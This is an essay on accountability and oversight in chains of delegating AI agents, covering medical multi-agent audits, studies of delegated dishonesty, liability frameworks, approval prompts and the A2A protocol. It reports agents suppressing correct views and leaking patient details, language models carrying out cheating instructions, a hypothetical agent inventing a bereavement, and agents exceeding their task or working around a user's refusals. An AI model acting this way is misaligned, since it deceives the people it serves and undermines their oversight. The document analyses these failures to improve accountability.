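Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, studied how medical multi-agent systems fail. They read 720 logs from six systems and listed ten recurrent failures. Two clinical experts then applied the list to 360 other logs, agreed with each other fairly well and found no failures missing from it. An automated auditor then looked for the ten failures in 14,400 cases, covering six sets of medical questions and several underlying models. It examined the agents' work at fixed steps without interfering.

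| Failure found by Zhu and colleagues | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Agents repeated their initial views instead of re-examining the evidence | 98.4% |
| An agent did not use the specialist knowledge its role called for | 42.7% |
| The final answer deferred to a role's authority | 28.8% |
| The assigned roles did not suit the case | 22.7% |
| An agent contradicted its own earlier view | 18.5% |
| An agent stated facts or visual details that the case did not support | 16.6% |
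| Agents left a conflict unresolved in discussion | 9.3% |
| The group suppressed a correct minority view | 5.1% |

Several of these failures resemble those in hospital referrals. Assigning a role that doesn't suit the case is like referring a patient to the wrong department. The next most serious referral failure is when the patient reaches the right department but the specialist lacks specialist knowledge. A human referral depends on the second doctor knowing something the first doesn't. When one model plays both doctors, a job title in the instructions may add very little knowledge.

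Early mistakes tended to go uncorrected in the discussion. In one case, an agent chose the correct answer at first but misread the label on a tissue specimen as a surgical clamp. The other agents could have looked at the image again, but the group based its discussion on the false description.

The auditor was somewhat too strict, so the percentages are probably too high. When doctors reviewed 200 of the failures it had flagged, they rejected 48, or about one in four. It was least reliable at judging unsupported facts and missing specialist knowledge. It missed only six failures among 200 cases it had passed. The 98.4% figure also needs care, because it counts a case if the repetition happens anywhere in it, and repeating a correct opinion is not wrong. The agents' fault was restating their views without going back to the evidence.

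As the agents combined their opinions over successive rounds, deference to authority rose from 35.3% of checks in the first round to 68.8% in the third. The cases that reached a third round may have differed from the others, so the extra rounds may not explain the whole increase. Still, adding rounds doesn't seem to be a dependable remedy. Working as a group improved answers for some combinations of model and question set, but many groups did worse than a single model when that model was already strong.

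Zhu and colleagues drew up their list from logs of two fairly recent models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. An earlier simulation, *Ask WhAI* (Moore, Kim and colleagues, 2025), used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and shows in more detail how a task can go undone because no specialist takes it on. The fictional patient was a child who suddenly developed severe obsessive-compulsive symptoms after an infection. Doctors have long disagreed about whether infections can cause such symptoms. Agents playing a neurologist, a psychiatrist, a rheumatologist and a paediatrician saw the child in turn and wrote in a shared medical record.

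Nobody had ordered a test for strep, the bacterial infection involved. Asked why, the psychiatrist agent replied, "Because we don't do strep tests. That is done by a pediatrician." The paediatrician agent usually deferred to the specialists. Each position is defensible, which is why the professional codes call for one named person to stay in charge of the whole case.

The order of the visits also mattered because early notes in the record strongly influenced later agents, even when new evidence contradicted the notes. Hiding those notes reduced the effect. The neurologist agent kept citing a published study as proof that infection was not the cause, although the study did not support that claim. The agents changed their conclusions mainly when the researchers inserted an invented article attributed to the American Academy of Pediatrics. The simulation used one fictional patient and one old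 model, so it provides little evidence of how common such behaviour is, but it suggests that a shared record can spread a mistake as efficiently as a correction.

### The Berkeley taxonomy

Medicine may be an unusual case, since agents playing doctors may imitate doctors' habits. Cemri, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked at a wider range of work in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* They identified 14 kinds of failure in 150 records of agents working together, largely on programming and mathematics. They then used a language model to label more than 1,600 records from seven multi-agent frameworks.

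In the latest version of the paper, about 44% of the failures are classed as system design problems, such as agents that repeat steps, ignore the task's specification or fail to recognise when to stop. Another 32% are problems of coordination between agents, and about 24% involve not checking the result properly. These are shares of all the failures found, so they don't show how likely a particular task is to fail.

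The individual entries are easier to compare with the professional duties. Failing to ask for clarification accounts for about 7% of failures, missing, incomplete or incorrect checks for about 17%, and withholding information from another agent for less than 1%. Comparing that last figure with the Denver hospital, where half the callers gave wrong or incomplete information, makes the agents look better than they should. Withholding can be identified from a log only if the log shows that the agent had the information, whereas in Denver a second doctor examined the patient.

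Most of these records come from models of GPT-4o's generation. Newer models probably repeat themselves less and follow specifications better, but it is less clear that they ask more questions. An agent may not need much ability to ask how many boxes are in a case, but it has to notice that the answer matters.

### An agent that consults and keeps the decision

The experimental system PrivMeSA comes much closer to a proper consultation. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed it for a hospital that wants advice from a powerful external AI model without handing over its patients' records.

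A small model inside the hospital, the local agent, manages the case. When it needs help, it drafts a question for one of three remote specialists: one for interpreting test results, one for diagnosis and one for deciding whether to admit the patient. Before sending the question, the system searches a local memory of earlier advice. The local agent may then use what it finds, carry on without help, or revise the question and send it. The specialist sees only the message and may ask for one further fact, which the local agent can supply or withhold. The local agent always gives the final answer itself, so the exchange is a consultation rather than a referral.

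Wang and colleagues trained the local agent by rewarding correct answers and penalising the disclosure of personal details, or of facts that were harmless alone but identified the patient when combined. They tested it on recorded emergency visits by 100 patients, to which they had added invented details such as employers and relatives. An attacker model then tried to match the outgoing messages with a register of 205,504 patients.

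With the larger of two local models, Gemma 4 12B, the trained system answered 59.2% of the questions correctly. An untrained version that consulted the same specialists answered 56.4% correctly, and the remote model with access to the full record answered 62.3% correctly. The trained system disclosed a personal detail in 0.9% of cases, compared with 94.3% for the untrained version. After linking each patient's visits, the attacker could narrow 92% of the untrained version's patients to ten or fewer people in the register, but none of the trained system's patients.

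The untrained version had clear instructions to protect privacy but disclosed the details anyway, because the specialists asked for them. Even in PrivMeSA's own set-up, with the memory and the option to refuse, an untrained model leaked in 90.3% of cases. After training with specialists that never asked personal questions, it still leaked in 80.8% of cases when it met specialists that did. Written instructions to keep information confidential therefore did little until the agent had practised refusing such questions.

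Consulting improved only some decisions. A local model that had the training but never consulted got 30.5% of diagnoses right, compared with 38.0% for PrivMeSA. On whether to admit the patient, it did slightly better than PrivMeSA, at 71.3% against 69.2%. Ideally, an agent would learn when advice isn't worth asking for.

The specialist PrivMeSA consults still can't examine the patient or the record, so the problem of curbside advice remains. In one visit, a competing system, PAPILLON, could not confirm whether the patient had undergone an invasive procedure, but it told the remote model that none had taken place. The remote model relied on this. PrivMeSA avoided the mistake by answering from memory, but Wang and colleagues did not measure how often its questions contained false statements.

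The memory also weakens accountability. In a test that began with an empty memory, reusing earlier advice reduced the number of messages the system sent by 15%. But the specialist isn't told about the later patient, so it can't object that the advice doesn't fit. Each stored lesson includes a record of where it came from, so an investigator could at least trace a bad one.

### Requests that nobody questions

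PrivMeSA had to learn to refuse requests that most agents carry out. These requests fall in the "zone of indifference" that Tomašev and colleagues warn about, where an agent follows instructions without scrutiny. In the glove order, every agent could check that the request was allowed without any of them checking whether a clinic would want 4,000 boxes.

An "authority gradient", a related idea from aviation, is a difference in rank or experience steep enough to stop people from speaking up. Tomašev and colleagues expect it to cause two problems among agents. A more capable agent may overestimate what the other one knows and send a request that is too brief. The receiving agent, trained to be agreeable and follow instructions, may then be reluctant to question it. A junior doctor who is afraid of the consultant is also reluctant to ask questions, but may have a reason to speak up if they worry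 about losing their licence if the patient dies.

Their remedy is "dynamic cognitive friction", which means that an agent should notice when a permitted request is ambiguous enough in its context to justify challenging the delegator or asking a person. The new Model Spec has an example, which thezvi reproduces. A user asks for chicken pad thai for under $20, and the model finds an old order confirmation that mentions a severe peanut allergy. Under the spec, the model should stop before ordering and ask whether to add a note about the allergy. It would be wrong to order without mentioning the allergy or to add the note without asking.

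A model has to be selective about which requests it questions, or people will switch the checks off. Clubic describes another example from the Spec, in which a user has asked the model to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse. The model should question a request for a chocolate fondant, but not one for cupcakes for their child's class.

Both examples depend on what the model knows about the user. An agent at the start of a chain may have the user's email and history, but an agent three calls later may have only a product name and a quantity. It can't notice a conflict with an allergy or a budget that nobody mentioned. Friction is likely to work best near the principal, but the agents furthest away take the irreversible action and have the least information that could make them suspicious. A delegator can compensate by explaining what the task is for. If B had known that the gloves were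 for one small clinic, 40 cases might have looked odd.

### When the first delegator is a person

Most delegation chains begin with a person, and people may ask a machine to do things they would not do themselves, so bad instructions don't always come from a misunderstanding. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports 13 studies of this behaviour with more than 8,000 participants.

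In many of the studies, participants saw the result of a die roll, reported it and earned more for a higher number, so they could make money by lying. When they reported the rolls themselves, about 95% were honest. Others delegated the reporting to a machine. About 75% were honest when they had to write explicit rules, such as what to report after rolling a three, but fewer than one in six were honest when they could set the machine a goal somewhere between accuracy and profit.

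The likely explanation is that setting a goal lets people profit from a lie without asking for one. Telling a machine to report every three as a six is plainly asking it to cheat, but someone who turns a dial towards "profit" can tell themselves that the machine chose how to make the money. The effect appeared whether or not participants had a choice about delegating.

In further studies, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for language models and for human agents. They did not consistently ask the models for more cheating, but the models carried out fully dishonest instructions far more often than the humans did. Explicitly forbidding the particular kind of cheating reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it.

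The models dated from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may refuse more often. The finding about people is less likely to go out of date, since it concerns what they ask for when an interface lets them be vague, and agents are built to accept vague goals. Small sums in an online game are also very different from a company's purchasing budget, where a dishonest instruction could earn much more but someone might get caught.

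OpenAI's new Spec addresses almost exactly this situation. In an example from Clubic, a user tells the model to get a $150 flight-change fee cancelled by any means, and the airline explains that it makes exceptions only for bereaved passengers. The model must admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay, rather than invent a death in the family. This returns the decision to the person who gave the vague instruction, who would then have to ask for a lie if they wanted one.

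In a longer chain, the vague goal may reach an agent that never deals with the user. The user says "by any means", A tells B to get the fee cancelled, and B invents the funeral. The user and A's deployer can both truthfully say they never asked for a lie, but that would not clear either of them under Thompson's test, which does not excuse deliberate or negligent ignorance.

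## Who answers to whom along the chain

Tomašev and colleagues propose a framework in which each agent is accountable for the whole task it accepts, including any part it delegates, and cannot escape responsibility by blaming a subcontractor. Claims for compensation then follow the contracts. The clinic's agreement is with B's deployer, so it seeks compensation from B's deployer, which can then claim against C's deployer under whatever terms those two firms agreed. The clinic doesn't have to deal with C's deployer or find out who it is.

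This resembles the group auditor's liability, but for agents it is only a proposal that has not been tested in deployment. The paper reports no experiment and describes its suggested changes to existing protocols as "merely illustrative". *AESP* (2026), which proposes an economic protocol for agents, calls the framework conceptual and matches its own components to the framework's requirements, but this does not show that the components work.

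### Who pays for the gloves

Suppose the glove supplier will not take anything back and the clinic has no use for the 3,600 extra boxes, so the loss is the full $32,400. The clinic claims this from B's deployer, because B accepted a request for 400 boxes and bought 4,000. B's deployer owes the clinic this money even though the wrong number came from C. It pays, then claims the money from C's deployer, whose terms cap its liability at $500. C's deployer pays $500, and B's deployer bears the other $31,900.

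C's deployer has a good reason for the cap, though the result looks harsh on B's deployer. C's deployer charged for a one-line answer and did not know that a $36,000 order depended on it. Suppose that one such answer in a thousand is wrong and causes a loss this large. Without the cap, C's deployer would face an expected loss of $32.40 per answer, probably far more than it charges. With the cap, the expected loss is 50 cents. Most of the loss then falls on B's deployer, whose agent knew what the number was for and could easily have prevented the loss by checking the supplier's listing. The drawback is that making its answers more reliable saves C's deployer at most 50 cents per answer in expected liability.

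The clinic was lucky that B's deployer had not capped its own liability. If B's terms had included the same $500 cap, the rule against blaming subcontractors would still have applied, but the clinic could have recovered only $500 from B's deployer. B's deployer would have recovered that $500 from C's deployer and lost nothing, while the clinic would have borne the remaining $31,900.

Now suppose that B's terms have no liability cap, but B's deployer is insolvent and has no assets. The clinic has a valid claim for $32,400, but B's deployer can't pay it. The clinic can't claim against C's deployer instead, because the two have no contract, and Tomašev and colleagues accept that A cannot hold C liable. Whoever winds up B's deployer may collect $500 from C's deployer, but the clinic would have to share it with any other creditors. Longer chains make this more likely, because a single insolvent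 firm in the middle can leave those before it unable to recover their losses from those after it.

A also failed to pass on the $5,000 ceiling. A accepted the whole purchase, so it answers to the clinic for that omission, but the clinic is A's deployer and would be claiming against itself. B's deployer would surely raise the missing ceiling in its defence. Claiming link by link does not settle how to divide a loss that both sides helped to cause.

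*Delegation Rights* (2026) suggests a different principle, under which responsibility falls on the party best placed to prevent, monitor or control the risk. That might leave the clinic with part of its own loss, since it could easily have included the ceiling. This principle is probably better at changing behaviour, but someone has to investigate the whole chain before anyone gets paid. Under link-by-link claims, the clinic only has to show what it asked B for and what it received.

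### An agent has nothing to lose

Tomašev and colleagues describe agents that assume liability and seek recourse from one another. An agent owns nothing, so each "liable agent" must stand for a deployer. In *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues point out that agents' identities are transient and that deterrents such as dismissal or liability do not apply to them. A deployer can shut down an agent and start an identical one under another name. The report therefore calls for an identifiable party to answer for each agent's actions, the business process it carries out and the guardrails around it.

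*The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) objects to regulations that describe agents as things that decide, arguing that this wording shifts accountability to "a non-existent subject". It argues that responsibility should rest entirely on the people who configure the agent. According to *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025), principals can also be liable for negligent selection if they do not take reasonable care in choosing an agent.

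Most of the scheme works if "agent" means "deployer", but weaknesses remain. If one company deploys both B and C, a claim between them only moves money within that company. If B's deployer is a shell company set up to run a single agent, a claim against it may be worthless. The framework partly addresses this by making the delegatee put up money before it starts work, but that money must again come from a deployer.

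### Signed reports

B's deployer pays for most of C's mistakes, so it has a reason to make B check C's work. The clinic would like to know whether B did, but A may have no access to C, and B's deployer may not want to reveal its suppliers. Tomašev and colleagues propose attestations, which are signed statements by one party about work it did or checked. In the glove order, this would work as follows.

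1. C answers that a case holds 10 boxes and signs the answer.
2. B checks the answer and writes a short report on C's performance. The paper's example of such a report gives the status of the subtask, a quality score of 0.87 and the computing time used.
3. B signs the report cryptographically, so that nobody can alter it unnoticed, and sends it to A with its own result and C's signed answer.
4. A checks the part of the work that B did itself, which here is the order.
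5. A judges whether B is able to check C properly. A does not repeat B's check, but it can rely on a certificate from a trusted third party that has examined how B monitors other agents.

The last step is difficult because two different checks could produce the same signed line, "pack size 10, confirmed". B may have compared C's number with the supplier's listing, or it may only have confirmed that C replied with a whole number. The clinic would still receive 4,000 boxes even if every signature in the chain were valid.

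*Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026) tests a prototype of part of this. Each deployer runs software, outside its agent's control, that signs a digital fingerprint of every output the agent releases. Both deployers also sign a record of each delegated call between them, so someone who steals C's key cannot falsely claim that B delegated a task to C. The records passed verification in all 30 tasks of a local test with working agents and for all 1,000 valid chains in a test on Amazon's cloud. In the local test, the signed records raised the average time per task from 771 to 813 milliseconds, so speed is unlikely to be the obstacle.

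In the glove example, such records would prove that B asked C and that C answered 10, which is what B's deployer needs to collect its $500. They would not show that 10 was wrong, and Liu and Yu acknowledge that a signature "cannot establish that an output was benign". Their design also depends on a registry that admits only authorised deployers, so it does not protect a market where anyone can sign up. Liu and Yu tested the records, but not whether anyone would pay for a mistake.

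Tomašev and colleagues accept that verification can fail. Their framework gives the delegator an agreed period to challenge a result. If software cannot settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides it. An error found after that period still damages the delegatee's reputation, even if the delegatee no longer owes any money. This would work for gloves, which somebody will count within days, but much less well for a badly drafted lease whose faults emerge three years later.

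### Delegating only what someone can check

A signed report is more useful if the task has a result that someone can check. Under what Tomašev and colleagues call "contract-first decomposition", an agent may delegate a task only if there is a precise way to verify the outcome. If the outcome is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the agent keeps splitting the task until each part matches an available check, such as an automated test for code. The two sides agree on the evidence before the work starts, and a delegatee that cannot produce it must decline the task.

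This suits the glove order well. B could have required C to send the supplier's listing with the number. A could have required B, before paying, to get a draft order from the supplier showing the total number of boxes. A simple program could then have compared that total with 400. That check would have caught the mistake even if C had sent the wrong listing.

Dividing a task into parts that can be checked works poorly for legal advice. Suppose a clinic asks whether it should sue a supplier. An agent can split off the parts that have definite answers, such as whether the cited cases exist and whether the quotations are accurate. Even if they all pass, whether the clinic is likely to win remains a matter of judgement, however finely the agent divides the question. Reid and colleagues name law among the fields where agents struggle most, because a qualified practitioner has to assess the work.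 They also name long-range planning, because there is no known best plan to compare with.

Reid and colleagues also describe a "task verification gap", in which someone checks each agent's output but no one compares the final result with what the user wanted. Contract-first decomposition could widen this gap by splitting the task into more parts, each of which passes its own check. It also adds handovers, and each one can garble the instruction.

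Tomašev and colleagues allow for work of this kind by saying that tasks with low verifiability need either highly trusted delegatees or expensive oversight, and that some parts should go to humans. They also expect disagreements over subjective work even when both sides have a precise rubric, which is one reason for the panels. These replies are sensible, but accepting them means giving up much of the original rule, because an agent that may delegate a legal opinion on trust no longer has to be able to verify the result.

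Checking also costs money. Tomašev and colleagues worry that safety could become a "luxury good" and that agents competing on price will skip expensive checks. They want a minimum level of reliability for all users and compulsory checks for some tasks, such as financial transactions and handling health data. The market will not supply these by itself, so a regulator or marketplace operator would have to impose them.

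### Insure the principal or ask again

Even with good checks, a principal cannot follow a chain of ten agents. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose *liability firebreaks*, points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything downstream or ask the principal for fresh authority. The parties fix these points by contract in advance, and an agent that accepts liability in effect insures the principal against the downstream agents' mistakes. The framework calls for stricter firebreaks for actions that are hard to undo, such as making a financial trade or deleting a database.

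Suppose there is a firebreak at B, just before it places the order. If B accepts liability, the clinic gets its $32,400 back, even if B's standard terms cap liability. B's deployer collects $500 from C's deployer and bears the remaining $31,900. Tomašev and colleagues call this liability "non-transitive". If that term also means B's deployer can't claim from C's, B's deployer bears the whole loss.

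The firebreak helps a clinic whose contract has a cap, but a clinic with an uncapped contract would have recovered the same amount without it. The firebreak also makes B's deployer decide beforehand whether to accept the risk and what to charge for it. If one order in a thousand goes wrong like this, the charge would have to be at least $32 on a $3,600 order. But with or without a firebreak, a promise to pay is worthless if B's deployer is insolvent.

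If B stops and asks, the result depends on what it shows the clinic. B assumes that 40 cases contain 400 boxes. If it asks permission to buy "40 cases, 400 boxes in all", the clinic will probably agree, and the mistake will go through with the clinic's approval. If the request shows the supplier's total of 4,000 boxes for $36,000, the clinic will refuse and lose nothing.

| Situation | Clinic bears | B's deployer bears | C's deployer bears |
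|---|---|---|---|
| Link-by-link claims, with C's liability capped at $500 | $0 | $31,900 | $500 |
| The same, with B's liability also capped at $500 | $31,900 | $0 | $500 |
| B's deployer is insolvent and has no assets | $32,400, less any share of C's $500 | $0 | Up to $500 |
| Firebreak at B, and B accepts liability | $0 | $31,900 | $500 |
| Firebreak at B, and the clinic sees the $36,000 total and refuses | $0 | $0 | $0 |
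| Firebreak at B, and the clinic approves "40 cases" | Open to dispute | Open to dispute | Up to $500 |

Tomašev and colleagues also suggest that a signed spending mandate could help implement a firebreak, because it caps what the principal can lose. The clinic's $5,000 limit would have done this if A had passed it on in enforceable form.

### What people do when agents keep asking

People get worse at answering requests for approval when there are many of them. Much of the evidence comes from coding agents, which ask the user before running a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so this figure is weak evidence by itself. Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers through a research firm and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a plainly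 dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. About 17% refused when it came early in a session, and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most of the requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. People did better in the experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), where participants who had to approve each action let through 96 of 238 actions (40.3%) that exceeded the agent's proper task. In the initial sample of 94 people, those who relied on rules they had written in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who had to approve each action.

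A request can also be impossible to judge, even for an attentive person. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. The request "Buy 40 cases" has the same defect. Refusing a request may not be enough either. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, one interviewee refused several requests, then saw the agent try another approach and could not tell whether it was still respecting the limit.

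Tomašev and colleagues foresee this problem, which they call alarm fatigue. They want routine steps to run without interruption, and the system to require a justification or manual intervention when uncertainty is high or something unexpected happens. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) reaches a similar view from a simulation, but adds that fewer requests help only if the remaining ones are those that matter. The simulation assumed how quickly people tire, so it cannot show how many requests are too many.

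That condition is harder to meet than it sounds, because B had a clear answer from C and nothing about the order would have looked uncertain to it. A firebreak would have stopped the purchase if it depended on the supplier's total or on whether the supplier accepts returns, but not if it depended on B's own uncertainty.

Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of requests to run a single command. The higher rate suggests that users read the plans, but it doesn't show that they are good at spotting danger, because they may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach. The clinic would probably do better with one approval request per purchase, showing the quantity, total price and supplier, than with a request at every step.

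### The person who takes the blame

Suppose the clinic's buyer approves "40 cases" at the end of a long day of such requests. The log now contains the name of a person who authorised the order, and B's deployer will point to it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this position after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A *moral crumple zone* is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had only limited control over it, which protects the system at the person's expense.

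One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators thought there was too much water in the cooling system and shut off the emergency pumps, and news reports blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full while the cooling water drained away. The plant's managers had also ignored persistent trouble with the filters that clogged on the night of the accident. Elish objects to treating the operators' mistakes as the whole explanation, though she does not deny that they made things worse.

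Firebreaks could create more people in this position. Asking the clinic for approval costs B's deployer almost nothing, while accepting liability could cost it $32,400. The deployer therefore has good reason to ask, and to word the request so that it gets a quick yes. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes a similar shift in medicine, where a nurse assigned to review a chatbot's advice takes the blame for missing a dangerous recommendation, while AI providers disclaim responsibility for downstream harm. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a system that would record each approval under the name of the person who gave it, but acknowledges that this would not stop people from approving things without evaluating them. The law treats anyone who signs a document in much the same way, but that is fairer when the signer had the time and information to read it properly.

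Tomašev and colleagues warn against creating moral crumple zones. They want the interface to reflect how important the human's role is and to make people evaluate flagged decisions carefully. Asking for a justification could backfire on the clinic's buyer, though. A buyer who cannot see how many boxes are in a case can still write a sentence justifying an order for 40 cases, and that sentence will make them look more responsible for the order afterwards.

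*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper on people working with drone swarms, proposes that humans control the purpose and limits of a mission rather than every movement of a drone. The clinic would likewise decide on 400 boxes and a $5,000 ceiling, and leave the pack size to the agents and the firms that deploy them. If B's deployer seeks the buyer's approval in order to reduce its own liability, its request should have to show the number of boxes and the total price. A buyer who saw that the order was for 4,000 boxes and approved it would have to explain that decision.

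## What agent-to-agent protocols say about a call, and what they leave out

A protocol is an agreed message format that lets agents from different companies exchange requests without special software for each pair. The format also affects accountability. If it had a required field for a spending limit, software could have rejected A's request to B until A filled in the $5,000. Without such a field, the limit reaches B only if A happens to include it.

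### The Contract Net

Computer scientists worked on delegation between machines long before language models existed. Reid Smith's *The Contract Net Protocol* (1980) describes a network in which a computer with a task to hand over, the *manager*, announces it to the others. The announcement briefly describes the task and states which computers are eligible, what a bid should contain and when bidding closes. Computers that could do the work send bids, and the manager awards the contract to the best bidder. The winner, or *contractor*, is responsible for carrying out the task, and the manager is responsible for monitoring it. The contractor then reports the result. A contractor can also divide its task and announce the parts, which makes it the manager for them.

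Smith's example was sensors tracking vehicles across an area. The sensors all served one system, so none had a reason to exaggerate in a bid, and nobody had to decide who would bear the loss from a mistake. In the glove order, A would announce the purchase and might choose B for its price. B would then announce its question about case sizes and choose C. A would receive only B's report.

### Agent2Agent

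The nearest current equivalent is Agent2Agent (A2A), which has tasks and reports but no auction. Google launched it in April 2025 and soon donated it to the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects. Version 1.0, the first stable release, came out in March 2026. Version 1.0.1 followed in May, according to *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) by AGNTCY, a project that builds identity software for agents. In August, Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reported that A2A was moving to the Agentic AI Foundation, a body within the Linux Foundation.

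More than 150 organisations, including direct competitors, support A2A, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026). Huawei uses it to connect Celia, its operating system's built-in assistant, with agents inside apps. Google, Microsoft and Amazon support it on their cloud platforms. These are the project's own claims, and the figure of 150 counts supporters, so it is little guide to how often one company's agent delegates work to another's.

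Suppose A, B and C all use A2A. A first looks for B's *agent card*, a file that B's deployer publishes at a fixed web address. According to Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a copy of the A2A data model, a card must include the agent's name, a description, a version number, an address for requests and a list of skills, which for B might include "purchasing medical supplies". The name of the company that provides the agent is optional. A company can sign its card so that A can verify which web domain it came from, but the clinic may not be able to tell from a domain name which firm to complain to.

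B's deployer writes the list of B's skills. In the developer guide *A2A v1.0*, Ghumare (2026) observes that other agents use this list to decide where to send work, so its examples are closer to product copy than to documentation. Tomašev and colleagues argue that a delegator needs a good model of what its delegatee can do. An advertisement is a poor basis for that model. A doctor making a referral, by contrast, can consult a register that the specialist did not write.

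A then sends B a message. It must have an identifier, a label showing which side sent it, and some content, which can be text, a file or structured data. The content could be just "Buy 400 boxes of examination gloves." Optional fields let A refer to earlier tasks or attach any other data. No standard field is for a budget, a deadline or the reason for the purchase. A could add "spend at most $5,000" to the text, but the message would be valid without it.

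AGNTCY points out that there is also no standard field in which A can name the skill it wants, so B has to infer it from the text. This makes it harder for B's deployer to control what B does for strangers, because software can block a request labelled "place order" more easily than it can recognise every sentence that asks B to place one.

B usually responds by creating a *task*, with an identifier and a status. The status can be submitted, working, completed, failed, cancelled, rejected or unknown, or it can show that B has paused because it needs more information or authorisation. B can reject a task before or after starting work on it. A2A lets B stop but doesn't require it to, whereas the GMC requires a colleague in doubt to get help.

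If B had been unsure about the case size, it could have changed the status to "input required" and asked A. It asked C instead. Ghumare explains that A2A lets an agent answer a request that takes little work with a single message, without creating a task. The "10" that cost the clinic $32,400 might therefore have no status or history of its own, and exist only as a line of text that C sent and B may not have kept.

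B orders 40 cases of gloves, returns the order confirmation as an *artifact* (A2A's word for a task's output), and marks the task completed. Google Cloud defines this status to mean the task finished successfully, but B decides when to use it. No status records whether the clinic has accepted or disputed the gloves. If A sends a complaint under the completed task's identifier, it gets an error, so it has to open a new task, which can refer to the old one. Tomašev and colleagues propose a challenge period, but the parties would have to arrange it in a contract or an extension to the protocol.

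### What A can see of B's work

A2A treats the agent at the other end as *opaque*, meaning A does not learn what model, tools or memory B uses, or how B plans to do the work. Version 0.2.1 of the A2A specification, from 2025, already described the agents it connects as "potentially opaque". Opacity makes commercial sense because competitors can let their agents work together without revealing how they built them.

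A can follow B's task by asking for the status at intervals, keeping a connection open to receive each change as it happens, or having B send notifications to a web address. These methods closely match the periodic, continuous and event-triggered monitoring that Tomašev and colleagues describe. But A receives only the status, the output and anything else B includes. While B waits for C, A receives the status "working", the same status it would receive if B were looking up the case size itself.

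The data model has no field for reporting that an agent has delegated part of a task. If it had one, B's deployer would have to leave it blank, lie, or admit to using C. Without one, A can't tell from B's silence whether B delegated anything. A could ask in ordinary language whether anyone else worked on the order, but would have no way to check whether B's answer was true.

A couldn't get the record from C either. A2A requires an agent to check that a caller is allowed to see a task before revealing anything about it, and each deployer decides who is allowed. C's exchange was with B, and C's deployer has never heard of A, so it has no reason to let A see its records.

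A2A has no field for an agent to sign for the work of the agents it delegates to, as a group auditor signs for the work of component auditors. It is much more exact about whether machines can connect. Ghumare reports that an agent should time out a notification delivery after 10 to 30 seconds, retry with increasing delays, and refuse to call addresses inside private networks.

Tomašev and colleagues treat authority and responsibility as part of delegation. An A2A message can state both in its text, but it is valid without them. The O'Reilly article makes the related criticism that A2A, while it helps agents find and talk to each other, does not show whether an action further down the chain legitimately follows from the original instruction. The article treats this as a separate problem from the one A2A solves, not as a defect in A2A.

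People who work on A2A describe it in similar terms. In the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026), Luca Muscariello, an engineer at Cisco, calls A2A "the syntactic layer" for communication between agents and sees room for richer semantics. (The same press release also credits A2A with "a common semantic model", so the project's own account is not entirely consistent.)

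This defence is fair on liability, because more than 150 organisations could hardly agree on one rule about who pays for surplus gloves. But A2A could have a field for limits, or for whether anyone else worked on the task, without taking a position on liability. The space for "current medication" on a hospital's referral form makes nobody liable, yet both doctors can see when it is empty.

Companies can add such fields through extensions. An agent lists an extension on its card and can require callers to comply with it. AGNTCY sketches an extension in which A would declare the skill, actions and resources it expects a task to involve. B could then reject unsuitable work when it arrives, before using any tools. The declaration could only narrow A's existing permissions, because otherwise A could gain new ones by claiming them. Nobody has registered this extension. AGNTCY promotes its own identity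 system for agents, so it has an interest in finding gaps in A2A, but anyone can confirm this gap by checking the list of fields.

A draft at the IETF, which develops many of the internet's technical standards, would add a "delegation_chain" field to the tokens that agents present when they ask for access. The field would record each delegation so far, which would help C's deployer find out who B was working for. It might not help A find out about C, because the token goes forward with the request.

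### Stopping to ask the principal

An agent that lacks the authority for a step can pause its task with the status "authorisation required". If it is working for another agent, that agent can pause its own task too, and so on until the request reaches a person. In AGNTCY's example, an engineer asks an agent to find out why an online checkout has slowed down and to fix it if that is safe. A specialist agent further along the chain wants to restart the payment service, which requires approval. Both agents pause, and the engineer sees the proposed restart in the context of the original goal.

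The same mechanism could carry a request from B to the clinic's buyer, as one kind of liability firebreak requires. Suppose B must ask before placing any order above $10,000. B pauses its task, A pauses the clinic's task, and the buyer receives the question. But the question is free text, so it may give the $36,000 total or only "40 cases".

A2A specifies how a request for approval reaches the buyer, but the current draft does not define what an approval covers, how long it lasts or how someone can revoke it. It leaves those rules to the agent's implementation, the issuer of the credential or an extension. Pausing the task does not by itself authorise anything. An agent also may not assume that a credential it obtains this way covers later messages on the same task, unless one of those three sources provides for it.

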